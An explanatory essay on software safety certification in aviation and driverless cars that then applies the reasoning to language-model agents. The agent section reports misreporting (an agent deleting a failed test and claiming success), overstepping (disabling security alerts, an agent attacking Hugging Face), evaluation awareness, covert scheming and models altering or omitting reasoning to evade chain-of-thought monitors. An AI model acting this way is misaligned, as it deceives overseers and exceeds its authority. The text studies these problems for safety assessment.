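The permitted probability of a catastrophic failure condition is about 100 times lower than that of a hazardous one. Yet Level A, which applies to software that could cause a catastrophic condition, has only two more objectives than Level B, which applies to software that could cause a hazardous one. Level A also requires someone other than the author to verify 30 of the objectives, compared with 18 at Level B. Nobody has shown that these differences make software 100 times more reliable.

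For Level A software, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Developers write requirements for the software and check them against the requirements for the aircraft system.
2. They turn these into detailed requirements and code, and record which requirement each piece of code implements.
3. Reviewers examine the requirements, design and code.
4. Testers write tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs.
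5. They measure MC/DC, which requires each condition in a decision to change the outcome by itself, and explain every gap.

A supplement called DO-333 lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs. They must justify every assumption and show that the method never reports a false property as true. They can't use test coverage to find gaps in code they have proved instead of tested, so they need another way to show that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. They must still run some tests on the real computer. Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs for the A380 before the supplement came out in 2011.

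The authorities audit this work in stages, although the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. After approval, the developer must analyse which parts each change affects and verify them again. If a fault appears in service, the authorities can order a repair or ground the aircraft.

Learned components do not fit this process, because nobody can trace a network's parameters to individual requirements. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI distinguishes components whose training ends before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight, and proposes starting with low-risk uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's approach, which it calls learning assurance, adds checks on the training data, the training process and how well the network handles new inputs. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed guidance for systems that assist people or work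 alongside them, leaving more autonomous systems for later. At the end of 2025, neither agency had a finished general standard for learned components in critical flight functions.

### How much does aviation's record prove?

The safety record of certified flight software is the strongest argument for informal methods. Daniels and Tudor found no case in nearly 30 years of an airliner being destroyed because DO-178B software failed to implement its requirements. If airliners flew a billion hours with such software in that time, then by the 3/p rule the record would support an industry-wide average of fewer than about three such accidents per billion hours. No feasible test programme could have produced evidence that strong.

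The average is much weaker evidence about any one new aircraft, and it counts only aircraft that were destroyed. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 that had just left Perth pitched up and slowed until its stall warning sounded. Its software had started using an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The pilots took over and landed safely, so the flight does not count against the software in Daniels and Tudor's record.

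It is also hard to tell from the record how much DO-178B contributed, because all of these airliners had most of the same other advantages. A fairly small number of experienced companies write the software, and they change it slowly and reuse designs that have worked. Aircraft have backup systems and trained pilots, and investigators study accidents in detail.

Littlewood and Strigini summed up the position behind DO-178B as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could demonstrate it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They acknowledged that some people called this a caricature. They also found that people cited their work to defend the standard, arguing that if a demonstration is impossible, it must be right to certify without one. But being unable to get one kind of evidence does not make another kind sufficient.

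The record is still a good reason to trust the next conventional flight control system from an experienced manufacturer. It is a much weaker reason to trust a carmaker's system that has similar paperwork but uses learned components, gets software updates every few weeks and has no pilot to take over.

### The 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, show how a failure can pass through this process. The aircraft's flight control software included a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. It took this angle from one sensor, although the aircraft had two. In both crashes that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. In the first crash, the pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

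A test that fed in a high angle-of-attack reading and checked for nose-down trim would have passed, because the software was required to respond to that reading. Neither full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) nor a proof that the code met its requirements would have revealed that the software didn't compare the two sensors.

Part of the mistake was the assumption in Boeing's safety assessment that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation. In the real flights, they also faced several other warnings at once. Boeing rated such an activation in normal flight as major, two grades below catastrophic. Under a standard like DO-178C, the rating determines how much checking is required, so rating a failure too low can also reduce later scrutiny.

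Boeing's redesigned software compares the two sensors' readings and activates at most once each time the angle becomes too steep. Reviewers could have asked for both changes before the crashes, but they would have had to question the requirements and the assumptions about pilots.

### What the car standards cover

Four voluntary standards supply much of the evidence in a driverless car's safety case. In Salako and Muhammad's summary, they deal with different sources of danger:

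- **ISO 26262** covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could control it. The rating sets how rigorous the development and testing must be.
- **ISO 21448** covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun blinding a camera that works as designed.
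- **ISO/PAS 8800** adapts both of these to AI components. A network that rarely saw wheelchair users in training would fall under it.
- **UL 4600** gives reviewers a structure for examining the safety case of an autonomous product.

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures but not for software. A company can follow all four standards without showing that its car crashes less often than a human driver.

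### The first global rules

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. Countries adopted the same requirements under two agreements, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. A member of that agreement that decides it cannot adopt a rule only has to give written notice of the reason, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

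The 1958 group's rules, Regulation 185, are not yet law. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated July 30 gives the member countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13 of the 62) do.

An automated car must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Manufacturers must support this with a safety case and evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. They also need an audited safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. According to the official session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on these elements and on monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

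Experts are still discussing some basic definitions. In May, they considered a proposal to count animals as road users, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. Officials are also writing guidance on how to apply the rules to particular vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026). Two national authorities could therefore disagree about whether the same safety case is good enough, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient decision would let the car into both countries.

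### Where Europe sets numbers

The European Union already had more specific rules for certain uses, such as shuttles in a fixed area. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than manual driving in comparable services and situations. A footnote suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), but a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice.

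At an average of 25 miles per hour, that limit is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about a third of the American rate in 2024. A manufacturer relying only on driving data would need 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its system meets the limit. That is nearly three times the distance Waymo's whole fleet had driven without a human driver by June 2026. The limit can guide the design and the manufacturer's own test targets, but an authority can't confirm before approval that the system meets it.

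The regulation also sets limits that an authority can test directly. One concerns a vehicle that cuts in front of the automated car. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is greater than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, β is its maximum braking, ρ is its reaction time and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For an ordinary car, the regulation assumes β = 6 metres per second per second, ρ = 0.1 seconds and τ = 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the limit is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, a gap of about 27 metres. If passengers are standing, the car has to brake more gently and the limit rises to 3.63 seconds. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

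At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. A car could meet all these useful minimum standards and still drive into a closed freeway lane.

### California's miles and safety cases

California finished a major revision of its autonomous vehicle rules on April 28, 2026. Companies must test first with a safety driver and then without one, and cover a minimum distance in each phase before they apply to operate commercially. The minimum is 50,000 miles per phase for cars and other light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For low-speed vehicles it is 10,000, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes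 a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The mileage is easy to check but gives little evidence of safety. A car with five times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's human benchmark would still have a 39% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Driving that far can expose a system that is plainly not ready, but most of the evidence for approval has to come from the safety case, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reviews and may consult outside experts about.

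The new rules are stronger on what happens after approval. Companies must report miles driven as well as crashes, so crash rates can be calculated, and must also report hard braking and stuck vehicles. They must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. If officials close off an emergency area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. These requirements address the kind of failures seen in San Francisco, which crash rates largely did not reflect.

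The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, speed, area or operation in bad weather without withdrawing its permit. Companies need approval for some technical and operational changes (Wilson, Mizerak and colleagues, 2026), so the original decision does not cover every later version of the car. Robotaxi companies need separate permission from the state's utilities commission.

### American and British rules

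US federal rules do not yet specify how well an automated car must drive. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects after the vehicles are on the road. The standards mostly cover equipment, some of which is useful only to a human driver.

On July 30, 2026, NHTSA partly exempted Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, from eight standards, including those for windshield wipers, rear visibility and brakes, according to the law firm Hunton (2026). None of the eight tests whether the car can recognise a pedestrian. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026), but it still needs permission from individual states. A condition of the exemption lets NHTSA issue operating authorizations and revise them as the technology develops, which gives it more continuing control than it has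 over an ordinary car.

NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first federal performance standards for automated driving. If the project takes the full three years, the standards are unlikely before the second half of 2029.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a car to pass a "self-driving test" by travelling autonomously, safely and legally. Under the Act, "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The government must publish principles for judging this, aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each car must have an authorised company responsible for making sure it continues to pass the test. According to a guide on Mondaq, giving false or misleading safety information will be a criminal offence, for which a named individual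 can also be liable. Many of the Act's provisions were not yet in force in early 2026.

### Should the rules set numbers?

The "careful and competent" standard does not specify how many crashes are too many. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected that nobody can currently measure the UN's version of this standard. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can determine whether it complies. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that usually wants stricter rules than carmakers do, also asked for objective criteria.

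The carmakers nevertheless prefer standards that rely on judgement in some places. The draft UN rules said that an automated car's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance replied that sensors can become blocked and other road users can behave unpredictably, and asked for a standard of unreasonable risk instead. The objection is fair, because no driver or machine could meet an absolute ban. But someone would still have to decide how much risk is reasonable, which is the same weakness the Alliance sees in the comparison with a careful human.

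The two groups disagree more sharply about who should decide. Consumer Reports warned that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance argued that outside review does not make a judgement less subjective, and that outside testers may not be able to assess these systems. The Nimrod safety case shows that an independent adviser can fail. But a manufacturer has a strong interest in approving its own car, and an outside reviewer has less reason to overlook a doubtful assumption.

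Numerical limits work well for things a regulator can measure before approval or soon after, such as how a car responds to a cut-in or how quickly a company answers an ambulance crew, but they work badly for very rare events. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that a proposed British reactor needed a protection system that failed on no more than one demand in a billion, a limit 100 times stricter than the one for Sizewell B's protection system 20 years earlier. Engineers' ability to check such figures had not improved to match.

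They suggested that regulators could set a less strict requirement for a system's early life, and openly treat the decision as a political one about acceptable risk. The limit on Zoox's fleet similarly restricts how many people a hidden fault could harm while evidence accumulates. The fleet would still be large enough to learn from. If 2,500 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 125 million miles, over which human drivers would have about 470 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark. An injury-crash rate much higher or lower than that would show up within months, but the death rate would take much longer to establish.

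## Does the same reasoning hold for agents built on language models?

Most of the reasoning about cars and aircraft still applies to agents built on language models, but it is harder to find tests that represent how people will use the agents. A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, so that it can run commands, edit files and send messages instead of only writing replies. A driverless car can do little except steer, brake and accelerate, whereas a coding agent with access to a company's computers can do much of what an employee could do from a keyboard, and the same model may be answering customers' emails elsewhere.

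### What carries over

Testers can check a specific claim about an agent, such as whether it deletes files outside its project folder, but not the general claim that it is "safe". Specific claims need careful wording because people instruct agents in ordinary language. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from a monitoring system, and disabled security alerts. It would have passed a test that checked only whether it had sent any messages.

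The arithmetic of failure-free trials is also the same. If testers put an agent through 3,000 realistic situations, each calling for one decision, and it does nothing dangerous, the 3/p rule lets them be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one decision in 1,000. If copies of the agent make a million such decisions a day, that could mean up to 1,000 dangerous failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the agent averages less than one a day, the testers would need about three million failure-free runs. A large developer could probably manage that many by running thousands of copies at once, but the runs would have to resemble real work, and someone would need a reliable way to judge each one.

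Testers should also run each situation more than once. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent can handle a situation correctly and then mishandle it on the next attempt. If it mishandles a situation in one run out of ten, it has a 90% chance of passing a single run but about a 12% chance of passing all of 20 runs.

Review has familiar limits too. Nobody can read a language model's parameters as rules, and neuron coverage is barely sensitive to its errors. Reviewers can read an agent's report of its own work, but the report may be false. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely overstated their success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

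### No fixed operating domain

Engineers can list the roads, speeds and weather in which a self-driving car will operate, but an agent's operating conditions are harder to list because they include every task a user might give it, every tool it can use and even the wording of its instructions.

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when facing a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute used a different test, in which a model could attack outside software developers in a simulated network. In that test, Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Financial Express' *AI can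 explain how it 'thinks'*.

So the two tests give different results on which model is more likely to exceed its authority. When the institute's testers told Astra that anything not listed was out of scope, the attacks became much less common. A claim based on tests with that instruction would not cover a customer who left it out. OpenAI accepted the general point when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

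Researchers can make tests more representative by taking past conversations, removing identifying details, and having a new model continue them before its release. *Predicting LLM safety before release* reports that, for GPT-5.4, this method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for types of misbehaviour whose rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on a set of deliberately challenging prompts were correct 54% of the time, little better than chance.

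That result is useful, but the direction of a change is much less informative than a failure rate, and past conversations may not resemble what people ask of a more capable model. Agents are the hardest case because a new agent may run a command that the original one never ran, so another language model has to invent the computer's reply. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in these replies can reveal that the situation is artificial.

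### When the model recognises the test

The statistics of testing assume that software behaves the same way under the same conditions, whether or not anyone is testing it. A language model can detect signs of a test, such as company records that look invented or an obstacle that seems planted, and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Of 3,000 clean runs, only the 600 it didn't recognise as tests are evidence about its behaviour in use, and they support an upper limit of about one failure in 200 runs. If it recognises every test, the runs support no limit. Testers can't easily correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

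Language models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic found some evidence of this in 2025, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When its researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some cases, but it still behaved at least as well as its predecessors.

Agents can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, the written reasoning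 mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

The model's interpretation of the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. It respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts where it identified the purpose correctly, but in 22.8% of those where it took the purpose to be resisting malicious instructions. This may be because a model that expects planted instructions treats a genuine warning as one of them. When Hsu and Arnesen then told the models only that this was an evaluation, the results did not change significantly. Stating a correct purpose and stating an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions.

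That experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison with real use, where the cases matched only approximately. It also means that testers can't simply subtract a fixed amount from a model's score. The test was still useful for comparing models, because models that did better on the test tended to do better in real use.

Models are recognizing tests more often. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, and similar scores on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developers intend. The new model more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and argues that similar scores on increasingly misleading tests mean OpenAI is losing ground on alignment. He may be right, but Hsu and Arnesen's results show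 that recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2's recognition that it was being tested influenced a choice in 43% of automated audits, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is strong, because without that estimate nobody can tell how far to discount the results.

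The same uncertainty affects evidence that training has worked. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that, for one model, special training cut the share of tests with covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4%. A few serious failures remained, and OpenAI said the model might also have become better at recognising tests. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company therefore intends to maintain parallel lines of argument.

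### How developers argue that a model is safe enough

A developer can argue that a model cannot do serious harm, that it would not, or that safeguards would stop it. Developers are losing the ability to make the first argument for the strongest models. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity capabilities in its system card, so it has to rely on the model's behaviour and on safeguards.

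Researchers have proposed safety cases to set out these arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It does not apply this to companies that build products on those models, although those companies often choose the agent's tools and instructions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on older safety-critical industries, where a safety case concerns use in a given context. A general-purpose model has no single context, so its developer needs either a separate case for each use or one argument broad enough for all of them.

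OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release. During research, when least is known about the model's behaviour, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring it. As the model gains access to more systems, the argument that it is safe has to rely more on its alignment.

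Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims about OpenAI's models that Apollo Research, an outside group, has agreed to assess. The claims show how different kinds of evidence fit together. "Subversion" means working covertly against the developer's intentions.

| Claim | Main support | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Review of training data and records, and expert judgement | An incentive that nobody recognised |
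| Demanding tests do not provoke subversion | Tests | The model recognises the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Operating record | Monitors missed the attempts |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Tests of the monitoring | The model hides its reasoning or writes none |

The third claim depends on the fourth. If monitors catch only one attempt in ten, a model that makes five attempts still has a 59% chance of a clean record.

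The fourth claim is also getting harder to support. Monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. In one OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter this reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some successful simulated attacks, GPT-6 Astra wrote no reasoning. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the newer model evades this kind of monitoring even better in some tests.

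Claims about isolation are closer to ordinary engineering. "A model in training cannot reach the internet" is a precise statement about a network, so engineers can check it without understanding the model, though it can still be false. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a model in training gained limited internet access on September 20, 2026, through a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

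The company now has its strongest models try to break out of their own containment, and it can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. Agents making a million decisions a day would make about 400 more decisions in that time. Someone also has to notice the problem before giving the order.

Someone must still judge whether all this is enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. The company's September 2026 guidelines also call for recorded dissents and approval by senior leaders, but they cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those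 for aviation or nuclear power.

Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of risks. Any safety case can miss a hazard, but the problem is worse for agents because a capable one, unlike a worn brake, can search for a way around a safeguard.

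Testing can at least lead a developer to reject a model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it was honest about its actions and stayed within its authority.

Outsiders can check only part of the argument. OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes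 it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.
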